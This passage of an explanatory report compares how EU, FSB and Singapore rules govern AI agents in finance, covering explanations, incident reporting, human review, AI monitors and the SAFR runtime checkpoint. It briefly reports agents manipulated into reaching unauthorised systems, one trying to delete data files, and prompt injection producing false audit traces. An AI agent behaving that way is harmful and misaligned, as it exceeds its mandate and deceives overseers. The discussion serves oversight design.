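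Six months is a short time for a disputed loan, although other laws may require firms to keep logs longer. Financial firms must keep these logs with the documentation that financial law already requires. A bigger problem is that the duty covers only logs the firm controls. If the Lyon bank rents its agent, some relevant records may be on the supplier's servers, and the bank will need a contract that lets it obtain them.

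The bank would also have to tell the nurse that it was using a high-risk system to make or support a decision about her, which Regulation B does not require of lenders. Before first using the system, the bank would have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deferred them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, including credit and insurance. It deferred them to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

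The amendment did not defer the disclosure duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission published guidelines on these duties less than two weeks before that date (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). If an AI system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty covers a bank's customer-service agent but not an agent that only reads files in the back office.

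Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The European Parliament and Council gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems on the market before 2 August, and this grace period has just ended.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 will probably have no practical effect until December 2027. Lawmakers did not defer the chapter that contains it, but the right depends on the high-risk classification, which they did defer.

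Even then, the rules may not cover many systems, because they apply to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly. For banks, the European Commission suggests referring to the existing definition of a material change in the models they use to calculate capital requirements. That definition may be hard to apply to an agent. The Lyon bank could introduce one in November 2027 and keep every instruction and permission the same, while the supplier replaced the language model every few months. Han's comparison of model releases suggests that such a replacement can matter, but it isn't clear whether it would count as a change in design.

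### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the meaning of an explanation

For now, applicants who are refused have to rely mainly on the GDPR for an explanation. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A bank can't necessarily avoid these rules by having an employee make the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA. In it, the EU's highest court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

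*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025, concerned the content of the explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

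An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce the ruling. CK challenged the refusal in another court, whose expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule over a full year, so that CK could check what the company told her.

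The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, one that let her understand which personal data the company had used. The Court reasoned that the purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step would therefore not be enough. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining a decision.

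The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the score Dun & Bradstreet gave her differed from the one that led to the refusal, the company also had to explain the difference. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case. Austria's general rule against disclosing trade secrets was incompatible with this requirement.

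Sending the nurse the agent's entire audit trail would be the same mistake as handing over an algorithm. But the Lyon bank might need the trail to know which procedure the agent actually applied. The word "actually" also makes faithfulness part of the legal test, as it is under Regulation B.

The Court's suggestion about different data would work well for the scoring model, because the bank could run it again with her full income of €4,700 a month and tell her whether she would have reached 660. The bank would find it harder to say what the agent would have done with a clearer payslip, since the agent might read the same file differently on another day. The bank could run the case many times and report how often the agent counted the second job, but the judgment concerned a conventional scoring method and doesn't settle whether such a report would be enough.

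Other laws help applicants whom the GDPR might not protect because a person had a real say in the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act will provide a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a person makes them, but only where EU law doesn't already provide that right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. It lets consumers ask for an explanation, give their views and have the lender review its decision.

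### DORA: the systems and suppliers behind an agent

The payables agent described earlier would not be high-risk under the AI Act, because it doesn't assess anyone's credit. DORA would still apply if an EU bank used the agent. The regulation has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment firms and most other financial businesses, and it covers their information systems whether or not those systems use AI.

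DORA makes a firm's board ultimately responsible for technology risk. The firm has to identify the systems that support its business, protect them, detect problems and plan for recovery. It must test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors require some larger firms to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. DORA doesn't prescribe tests for language models, so a bank would have to decide how to test an agent's tools and login credentials.

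Firms must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. For a rented agent, the register might include the vendor, the developer of the language model and the cloud company that runs it. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must also report developments that could materially affect its service.

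Banks may use certificates and audit reports obtained by their suppliers, but for these functions they cannot rely on them alone over time. That would rule out the reliance on suppliers' own assurances common among British firms. An audit can establish what a supplier logs and who has access to those logs, but it is less likely to explain why a language model misread an invoice.

The European authorities for banking, insurance and securities directly oversee the suppliers they consider critical to the whole financial sector. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops language models, though banks can rent such models through the cloud companies.

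### A supplier's failure on the reporting clock

Suppose a Dutch bank rents a payables agent, and a faulty update installed by the supplier causes the agent to attach some customers' invoices to other customers' draft payments. DORA requires the bank to report the failure if it is a "major" incident. An incident can qualify as major if it affects a critical service and meets two further criteria, such as affecting more than 10% of the service's customers and seriously compromising data confidentiality.

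| Time | Event | What the bank needs from its records |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 13 October, 07:00 | The supplier installs the update | The version and time of the change |
| 09:40 | A customer complains, and the bank becomes aware of the failure | The draft payment and the invoice attached to it |
| 15:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | The number of customers affected and the data exposed |
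| 19:00 | The initial notification is due, four hours after classification; the bank sends it at 18:30 | The basic facts and the time of discovery |
| Friday 16 October, 18:30 | The intermediate report is due, 72 hours after the initial notification; the bank sends it at 16:00 | The likely cause, the current status and any misdirected payments |
| Monday 16 November | The final report is due, one month after the intermediate report | The root cause, the losses and the repairs |

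The initial notification must also arrive within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of the incident, in this case by 09:40 on Wednesday. If the bank classifies the incident as major only after that deadline, it has four hours from the classification to send the notification. It must update the intermediate report when normal service resumes, and the final report is due within a month of the latest update.

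The bank must report the incident even though the supplier caused the failure. To classify the incident by 15:00, the bank needs to know which invoices went to which customers, and the supplier may be the only one with that information. The contract needs to give the bank access to the logs within hours, because a right to audit the supplier next spring would come too late.

The bank must tell customers without undue delay if the incident affects their financial interests. If the invoices contained personal data, the GDPR may also require a report to the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovery. That report would be due at 09:40 on Friday, almost nine hours before DORA's deadline for the intermediate report.

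An agent's bad judgement might not trigger DORA's incident-reporting deadline. DORA defines a technology incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of information systems and harms data or services. The case of the nurse who didn't get her loan because of a missing payslip probably doesn't fit this definition, because nothing was wrong with the security of the bank's systems. The reporting duty is broader for payments, since banks must also report major payment incidents that have nothing to do with technology.

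### Overlaps and disagreements

In 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the AI Act with banking and payments law. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA factsheet AI Act implications for the EU banking and payments sector* reports that the EBA found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines. The EBA planned to promote a common approach in 2026 and 2027 among the national authorities that supervise finance and enforce the AI Act.

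Hogan Lovells replies that rules can fit together imperfectly even when they don't contradict each other. A bank that satisfies its financial supervisor doesn't automatically comply with the AI Act. The Dutch bank's two deadlines on the same Friday are a small example, since both laws are clear but the bank has to run two reporting processes during one emergency.

There is also some evidence that banks are not yet applying existing principles to AI. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the European Central Bank found only a few examples of firms effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models.

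The insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on how existing insurance law applies to AI systems outside the high-risk category. EIOPA expects record-keeping, explainability and human oversight in proportion to the risk. The securities authority, ESMA, told investment firms in May 2024 that their management remained responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools made them.

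None of these statements sets separate rules for agents. The European Parliament and Council mentioned "Agentic AI" in the 2026 amendment, but only in a list of codes describing which technologies an outside testing body is qualified to assess. Credit and insurance systems don't need outside assessment, so the mention has little effect on banks.

Businesses and consumer groups disagreed most openly about the delay. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, more than 110 European companies, among others, lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the high-risk rules. The delay for credit and insurance was sixteen months. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* describes a November 2025 European Parliament resolution that also emphasised avoiding unnecessary burdens on finance. BEUC, the European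 consumer organisations' group, criticised the Commission's wider plan to simplify digital law as deregulation that would mainly benefit large technology companies.

The companies' complaint about timing was reasonable, because the Commission missed its February deadline for the classification guidelines and the technical standards were also late. But a later start would have addressed that without exempting systems already in use. Under that exemption, a bank that introduces a lending agent before December 2027 may avoid the high-risk duties for years, while a competitor that introduces one just after the cutoff must meet them from the first day.

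## The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices and the limits of human review

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a Basel-based body through which national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions coordinate financial policy with international institutions and groups of regulators. Unlike the European Union, it can't make law. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published as a consultation draft on 10 June, contains twelve practices that firms may adopt. The FSB calls them a "menu" and says they are not an international standard. The law firm Skadden nevertheless expects them to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026).

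Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve chairs the committee responsible for the practices. The FSB's draft devotes several pages to AI agents, which the Federal Reserve had left out of SR 26-2 less than two months earlier.

The final report followed on 15 October, with stronger recommendations on agents. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB now wants more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks involved.

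The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance warns instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because an agent told to clear the invoice backlog by Friday might need its mandate to say that it can't just pay every invoice unread, which a clerk would already know.

### What the practices cover

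The first four practices concern the whole firm. The firm's board sets the direction for AI, and the firm assigns responsibilities, adds AI to its existing risk management, and adapts as the technology changes. Practices five to ten apply to each use of AI and cover risk assessment, the choice of system, data, explainability and transparency, performance, and human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers.

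A small firm or a low-risk use may need only some of these practices. The FSB expects more from large, closely connected firms and from those that use AI in critical functions.

### Explainability and its substitutes

In the June draft, the FSB distinguishes global explainability, which concerns how a system behaves overall, from local explainability, which concerns how it reached one result. For the nurse's credit score, a global explanation would give the main factors across all applicants, and a local one would give the factors that lowered her score. For the agent that read her payslips, a local explanation would trace the reasoning steps, tool calls and intermediate decisions that led to the outcome.

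Much of that trace is an audit trail, and the FSB acknowledges that such records improve understanding "short of full explainability".

Techniques for explaining older models have their own weaknesses. The FSB cites *Managing explanations* (2025), by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. Some common techniques estimate how much each input contributed to a result, while others look for a change in the inputs that would have reversed it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these explanations can be inaccurate, and that similar cases can receive different explanations. An explanation of one case may not apply to others, and no generally accepted measure distinguishes good explanations from misleading ones.

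Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors adapt their model risk guidance, which is mostly too general for advanced AI. Supervisors could accept less explainability in exchange for better performance if the firm has adequate safeguards. When banks use AI to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could restrict complex models to certain risks or set a floor that limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. Supervisors would also need to train their own staff to evaluate the models.

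The FSB similarly advises firms to combine explanation methods and, where these fall short, to add "compensating controls" such as narrower permitted uses, comparison with another model, more testing and closer human oversight. If the remaining risk is too high, it advises them to consider a more explainable system, even one that performs worse.

In one example in the draft, an insurer uses a language model to help process claims. The vendor admits that it doesn't fully understand how the model arrives at its outputs. The insurer asks the model to show its reasoning, but knows from recent research that the stated steps may differ from the real ones. It therefore gives the system to only some of its claims staff, requires a qualified person to check each output before use, and sends nothing from the model directly to customers.

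The less a reviewer can learn about why a system produced an answer, the more of the system's work the reviewer has to redo to check it. The insurer's staff can compare a summary with the original claim, but would find it much harder to check an opaque estimate of whether the claim was fraudulent.

The FSB suggests tailoring transparency to the audience, with different information for customers, auditors, boards and supervisors. It doesn't think firms must always disclose that they use AI, but firms may need to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, when AI could materially affect a decision about them, and how to challenge the result.

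### Suppliers and security

The FSB warns that a supplier may replace the model underneath a product without adequate notice. Some international banks therefore put notification clauses in contracts, reassess products periodically and check release notes for unapproved AI features. They also ask suppliers for standard disclosures about their models. The FSB says these disclosures may describe how a model was built but not how a bank can safely connect it to its own systems.

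If a bank can't get enough information from a supplier, the FSB suggests extra testing, low-risk uses at first and stricter approval of certain actions. The bank can also decide not to use the supplier. In the EU, DORA requires banks' contracts for critical functions to include audit rights, whereas a bank relying on the FSB's practices has to negotiate for them.

For cyber risk, the draft recommends least privilege for agents and any agents they direct. It also describes access controls that can grant or withdraw permissions in real time. Firms should monitor which tools an agent uses, because an agent that queries more customer records than its task requires may be exceeding its mandate or under someone else's control.

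DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a life insurer whose tests showed why these limits matter. Testers manipulated agents into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. These results support both testing agents and restricting their access before anyone knows how they will behave.

When the FSB (2026) announced the draft practices, it said that it had not developed them to address recent risks from the most advanced AI models, although some of them would help.

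### Which decisions people should review

The FSB lists six common forms of human oversight. The examples below apply them to the payables agent.

| Form | How it could work for the payables agent |
|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person approves every payment |
| AI in the loop | Software flags unusual payments, and a person responds |
| Human on the loop | The agent pays routine bills, and a person steps in when it is unsure |
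| Human in command | Managers decide how much the agent may do alone and set its limits |
| Kill switch | Staff can stop the agent or return the work to people |
| Contestability | A customer can challenge a payment and have it corrected |

The FSB considers it impractical for people to monitor every decision in real time as the use of agents grows, because an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. It intends the "human in command" approach for highly autonomous systems such as agents, and suggests that people approve high-risk actions and steps outside an agent's original scope. For payments, especially those using customers' money, the draft suggests having one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, limiting access to payment systems and keeping an audit trail.

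With only a £10,000 value threshold, the furniture maker would miss the £8,400 invoice with the new account number. A second trigger for any change of bank details would catch it. Triggers based on the agent's confidence are weaker, because an agent that misreads an invoice may still assign high confidence to its reading.

The draft's case study of fraud detection shows why it matters what people review. A large international bank already had AI systems monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from payments, cards and digital banking. It then built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. Fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it takes effect.

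Even at one second per signal, people would need more than 22,000 hours to review a single day's signals. Reviewing the rules is feasible because there are far fewer of them. The FSB reports that the agent helped to create or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules and to cut fraud losses by over 20% from a year earlier. It doesn't report how many proposed rules the analysts rejected or how many legitimate payments the new rules blocked, so the evidence that the arrangement is workable is stronger than the evidence that the reviews are effective. A mistake in an approved rule could also affect thousands of payments before anyone notices.

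### How many reviewers an agent needs

The number of reviewers needed is the number of items per day, multiplied by the time it takes to review each one and divided by the hours a reviewer can work in a day. Suppose 2,000 businesses use the payables agent and each receives 25 invoices a day, making 50,000 invoices. The agent takes four steps per invoice, and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day.

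| What the bank's staff review | Items per day | Time per item | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 200,000 | 30 seconds | 278 |
| Every proposed payment | 50,000 | 1 minute | 139 |
| The 4% of payments that meet a trigger | 2,000 | 5 minutes | 28 |

If the agent took 300 steps per invoice instead of four, reviewing every step would require more than 20,000 people. The triggers reduce the work enough that the bank can spend five times as long on each difficult payment as it could if it reviewed every payment.

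The bank could also leave approval to its customers, as in the original example. Each business would then spend about 25 minutes a day approving its own payments. This would solve the staffing problem, but the bank would depend on 2,000 bookkeepers staying attentive.

### How well people catch errors

These figures hold only if reviewers notice errors. People often trust automated advice too much, which is called automation bias. Some of the clearest evidence for it comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to under 50%.

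Training does not necessarily prevent this. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Those who received only sound advice from a language model scored about 85% on diagnostic cases, compared with about 73% for those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases.

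Comparing two account numbers is easier than reading a mammogram, so bank staff might do better. But errors would be much rarer at a bank than in these experiments, which makes it harder to stay alert. Suppose 20 of the day's 50,000 payments are going to the wrong account and the triggers flag 16. If reviewers stop 70% of those, about 11, nine bad payments still go through. Each reviewer would see about 70 payments a day and a real error only about every other day.

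The FSB recommends investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, in case they are rubber-stamping. In this example, though, a perfect reviewer would approve more than 99% of payments, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The bank would learn more by occasionally adding payments it knows are wrong, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons.

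### Using AI to monitor agents

The FSB accepts that AI may sometimes have to do the monitoring, though firms and individuals remain accountable. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* notes that some securities regulators are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. A monitoring model can read all 200,000 steps in the example without getting tired.

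The main objection is that the monitor may have the same faults as the agent. If both use the same language model, an invoice that is ambiguous or contains hidden instructions could mislead both in the same way. A monitor that caught 80% of the nine bad payments that went through would miss about two, but one that shared most of the agent's blind spots and caught only 20% would miss about seven.

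A monitor bought from another company may still make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were especially correlated among larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. The study used test questions rather than payments, but its findings give banks a reason to measure how often a monitor misses the agent's actual mistakes, as well as its overall accuracy.

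The FSB says that comparing two systems is most useful when they rely on different data or methods. If a runtime checkpoint like the one Singapore proposes used ordinary software to check the payables agent's account numbers, that check would not share the language model's misreadings. But the software could not judge whether a letter announcing new bank details was genuine, so the bank would still need someone to telephone the timber merchant on a number it already had.

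## Singapore: guidelines for all AI and a checkpoint before each action

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and supervises banks, insurers, brokers and payment firms. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines setting out how it expects firms to manage AI risk. They cover agents, which the American agencies had left out of their model risk guidance in April. In July, MAS and a group of companies had published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a design for a runtime checkpoint between an agent and the systems it acts on. SAFR is an industry proposal that no firm has to adopt.

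### One set of guidelines for every kind of AI

The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation. A Singapore bank therefore doesn't have to work out whether its agent is a "model", as an American bank does, or serves a high-risk purpose, as a European bank does. If the nurse had applied to a bank in Singapore, the guidelines would cover both the scoring model and the agent that filled in its fields.

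*Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (Xinhua, 2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from other companies, and do all this in proportion to the risk. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) adds that the board and senior management should set the firm's policies, procedures and risk appetite, which is how much risk it is willing to take. A board might decide, for example, that no agent may release customers' money without a person's approval.

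According to Waystone's *WCS Consultation MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026), a compliance consultancy's summary of MAS's November 2025 draft, a firm would need a consistent way to identify where it uses AI and a complete, up-to-date inventory that includes AI from other companies. It would then assess each use by its complexity, its impact on customers, operations and compliance, and how heavily the firm relies on it.

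The payables agent would rate high on impact, because its mistakes could cost customers money, and high on complexity, because its language model is opaque. Its reliance rating would depend on how carefully people check its drafts. A tool that summarises staff meetings could use the same model and still rate low on impact and reliance.

These ratings determine how much else the firm has to do. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists controls that include data management, transparency, explainability, fairness, testing, human oversight, monitoring and change management. MAS proposed that firms apply each control where it is relevant and in proportion to the assessed risk, so a firm might have to explain almost nothing about the meeting tool. This gives firms more discretion than the EU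 data protection law in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, which concerned only a cheap phone contract.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' list does not include logging. A bank would still need some logs, because without records of an agent's past behavior it can't monitor the agent or tell what a new language model has changed. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

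CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that, under the final guidelines, firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver even when another company develops, operates or provides it. Many firms elsewhere might object to this, judging by the Cambridge survey.

MAS doesn't fine firms for departing from its guidelines, but it may consider how well a firm follows them when assessing its overall risk. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than SR 26-2 does in the United States.

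Firms can implement the guidelines in phases:

| Date | Sections | What firms should have in place |
|---|---|---|
| From 7 October 2027 | 3 and 4 | Oversight and risk management systems |
| By 7 October 2028 | 5 and 6 | Life-cycle controls, and the staff and skills to run them |

The order could leave a gap between assessing an agent's risk and controlling it. In the draft, the inventory and risk assessment were part of the risk management systems, while testing, monitoring and human oversight were life-cycle controls. A bank could therefore list an agent as high-risk in October 2027 and have another year before the matching controls are expected under the guidelines. Banks would be sensible to put those controls in place first for an agent that can move money.

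### From the draft to the final version

The consultation on the draft ran until 31 January 2026. In its response, ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, strongly supported MAS's aim of promoting responsible AI use while protecting consumers and financial stability. Tan reports that MAS found "strong support" among respondents for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk.

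Firms have good reason to like that approach because it lets them judge how much control is enough. But it also means they don't know what examiners will consider adequate, a problem the American Banker column described in the United States.

MAS originally proposed a single 12-month transition period, acknowledging that some firms were further along than others. The final guidelines keep 12 months for Sections 3 and 4 but allow 24 months for Sections 5 and 6. The extra year should help smaller firms most, because testing and monitoring an agent takes more specialist staff than adding it to a list.

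MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what additional guidance on agents would be useful, according to Tan. Before the guidelines were final, Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, believed a principles-based approach would help firms manage risk proportionately as AI evolves. The American agencies cited rapid change as a reason to exclude agents, whereas MAS applied general principles to them immediately and postponed only the specifics.

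Firms can get practical help from a toolkit produced by Project MindForge, an industry project backed by MAS. A consortium of 24 organisations, including banks and insurers, developed the toolkit, and MAS published it on 20 March 2026. It covers traditional, generative and agentic AI (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector*, 2026). FF News reports that the toolkit's handbook has four sections that follow the structure of the draft guidelines, with a supplement of case studies from financial firms. Because the handbook came out more than six months before the final guidelines, firms will need to check its advice against the final text.

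### How the checkpoint works

MAS published the SAFR white paper on 3 July 2026. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists eight companies that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. They intended it for agents that act on their own, for instance by starting payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit.

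SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) adds that SAFR doesn't anticipate what future guidance might contain. MAS confirmed in a written reply to Parliament in August that its guidelines cover agents, so a bank that doesn't use SAFR still has to control its agents in some other way. Adopting SAFR wouldn't be enough to meet the guidelines, which also cover matters such as board oversight and the inventory.

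*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) reports that the white paper identifies three weaknesses in how firms now govern agents. Firms check models before deployment and audit them afterwards, but they don't check each action just before it happens. When an agent refers a case to a person, the referral may be only an email or a flag on a dashboard, with no deadline and no audit record. Because each firm has built its own safeguards, one firm's don't work with another's.

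Under SAFR, an agent submits a "governance envelope" before it acts. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as a structured record of the proposed action, the reason for it and the evidence supporting the decision. The envelope includes an "action trace" of the tool calls the agent made, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.

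The checkpoint then compares the agent's claimed identity with a register of known agents. It does this before any other check because the bank needs to know which agent is acting to apply the right payment limit. A bank can register its own agents fairly easily, but customers' agents are harder to identify. "Know your agent" protocols address this problem.

Once the checkpoint has identified the agent, it looks up the relevant rules in the controls repository. The rules can come from the firm's policies, regulations, the terms of a product or a customer's mandate. Boksic explains that SAFR separates generic controls from those specific to AI. Generic controls include authorisation checks and exposure limits, which ordinary software can apply with a definite yes or no, for example by checking a S$60,000 payment against a S$50,000 limit. AI-specific controls cover matters such as the quality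 of the agent's evidence, and their results are often probabilistic. For example, a bank can only estimate whether a blurred invoice supports a payment.

The disposition engine applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes:

- **Auto-execute:** the action goes ahead.
- **Observe:** the action goes ahead, but the engine flags it for monitoring.
- **Escalate:** the action waits for a person to decide.
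- **Deny:** the engine rejects the action.

Boksic lists five factors a firm can use to adjust these outcomes: reversibility, the amount of money involved, the severity of any effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or unusual the action is. The escalation rules are a concrete form of the approval triggers the FSB recommended in October.

Finally, the audit log records the decision. Firms can add entries but not rewrite old ones, and any tampering should be detectable. Each entry contains the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the outcome, the rules the engine applied, the basis for the outcome and the time each stage took. The American brokerage rule is less specific about what an agent's records should contain.

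### In the agent or at a gateway

Firms can install the checkpoint in two ways, as Fintech News Singapore explains. With native integration, the firm builds the agent to produce a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems.

Native integration should give the checkpoint more information about the agent's purpose and evidence. But it requires the firm to modify the agent, which may be impossible if the agent is rented. A gateway suits rented agents better because it works from outside the agent. It would receive a request to send S$18,000 to a particular account, but it might not receive the invoice behind the request unless the agent had also retrieved that through the gateway.

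A gateway is also useful when an agent's own record is wrong. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated prompt injection could cause an agent to submit a false but internally consistent trace. He therefore recommends an independent record of the traffic between the agent and other systems. His employer, Treblle, sells software that produces such records, but the argument is sound. If the agent's trace includes a supplier lookup that the gateway did not record, the bank has reason to stop the payment.

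Neither arrangement helps if the agent can reach the payment system by another route. The bank has to restrict the agent's credentials so that the payment system accepts its requests only after they pass the checkpoint.

### A treasury agent proposes four payments

In a hypothetical example, a food importer in Singapore lets its bank's treasury agent pay suppliers. The mandate allows payments of up to S$50,000 each and S$100,000 a day in total, and only to payees on an approved list.

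The bank has set up the disposition engine to deny any payment to an account that isn't on the list. If a payment would exceed either limit, the engine sends it to the importer's finance manager. If a payment is within the limits but more than twice the usual amount for that payee, the engine lets it through and flags it. All other payments go ahead automatically.

On one Tuesday in November, the agent proposes four payments, and the log records the following:

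| Time and proposed payment | Agent's stated reason | Basis for the outcome | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:12, S$18,000 to a freight company | October shipping invoice | Approved payee, usual amount, within both limits | Auto-execute | 0.4 seconds |
| 10:40, S$46,000 to a packaging supplier | Cartons for Lunar New Year | Within both limits, but the usual amount is S$20,000 | Observe: paid and flagged | 0.5 seconds |
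| 14:05, S$9,000 to a repair company | Urgent cold-store repair | Payee not on the approved list | Deny: nothing paid | 0.2 seconds |
| 15:20, S$48,000 to a rice mill | Deposit on the December order | Would bring the day's total to S$112,000 | Escalate: finance manager approved at 15:46 | 26 minutes |

Each entry also holds the agent's identity, the mandate in force at the time, the rules the engine applied and the full envelope, including the trace.

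The rice mill's payment is under the S$50,000 limit, and the engine escalates it only because S$64,000 has already gone out that day. The checkpoint has to keep this running total itself, because a language model could miscount or omit a payment.

The rejected payment does not appear on the importer's bank statement, so the log may be the only lasting evidence of it. If the repair company's invoice is fake, the 14:05 entry would help the bank find out which document misled the agent and whether other customers had received it. If the cold store really is broken, the importer needs a quick way to add the company to its list.

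The packaging payment shows a weakness in the "observe" outcome. By the time anyone looks at the flag, the supplier has the money, and an instant transfer can be hard to recover. The bank might do better to escalate payments like this one, which are both unusual and hard to reverse. But then the finance manager would have more to review, and the importer might pay some genuine suppliers late.

The last entry shows that she approved the deposit after 26 minutes, but not whether she compared it with the order or clicked "approve" as soon as she returned from a meeting.

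### Pilots without published measurements

The companies have applied SAFR to three kinds of work, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. In payments and treasury operations, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and produce structured assessments for compliance staff. In client work, they generate insights and draft materials within approved content limits. Fintech News Singapore reports that the examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife.

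A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describes these as tests, but neither it nor the other two accounts gives measured results. The accounts show that firms in several parts of finance found the design usable, but not whether the checkpoint reduced errors or fraud, or how many actions passed through it.

A bank deciding whether to adopt SAFR would want to know how many harmful actions the checkpoint stopped and how many it missed. It would also need to know what share of legitimate actions the checkpoint blocked or delayed, and how many went to a person. These figures would depend on each firm's rules as much as on the framework, so good results at Mastercard might not carry over to a small insurer.

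More evidence may come from the industry pilots and sandbox experiments that Singapore's new Future of Finance Institute will support. A sandbox is a restricted setting in which firms can try out a product under supervision. Companies elsewhere are developing similar controls without waiting for a regulator. PYMNTS reports that in May Fiserv, an American company that supplies technology to banks, launched agentOS, a system with kill switches, human approval and audit trails. Six banks helped build it, and two institutions were running a test version by August.

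### Permitted actions and sound reasons

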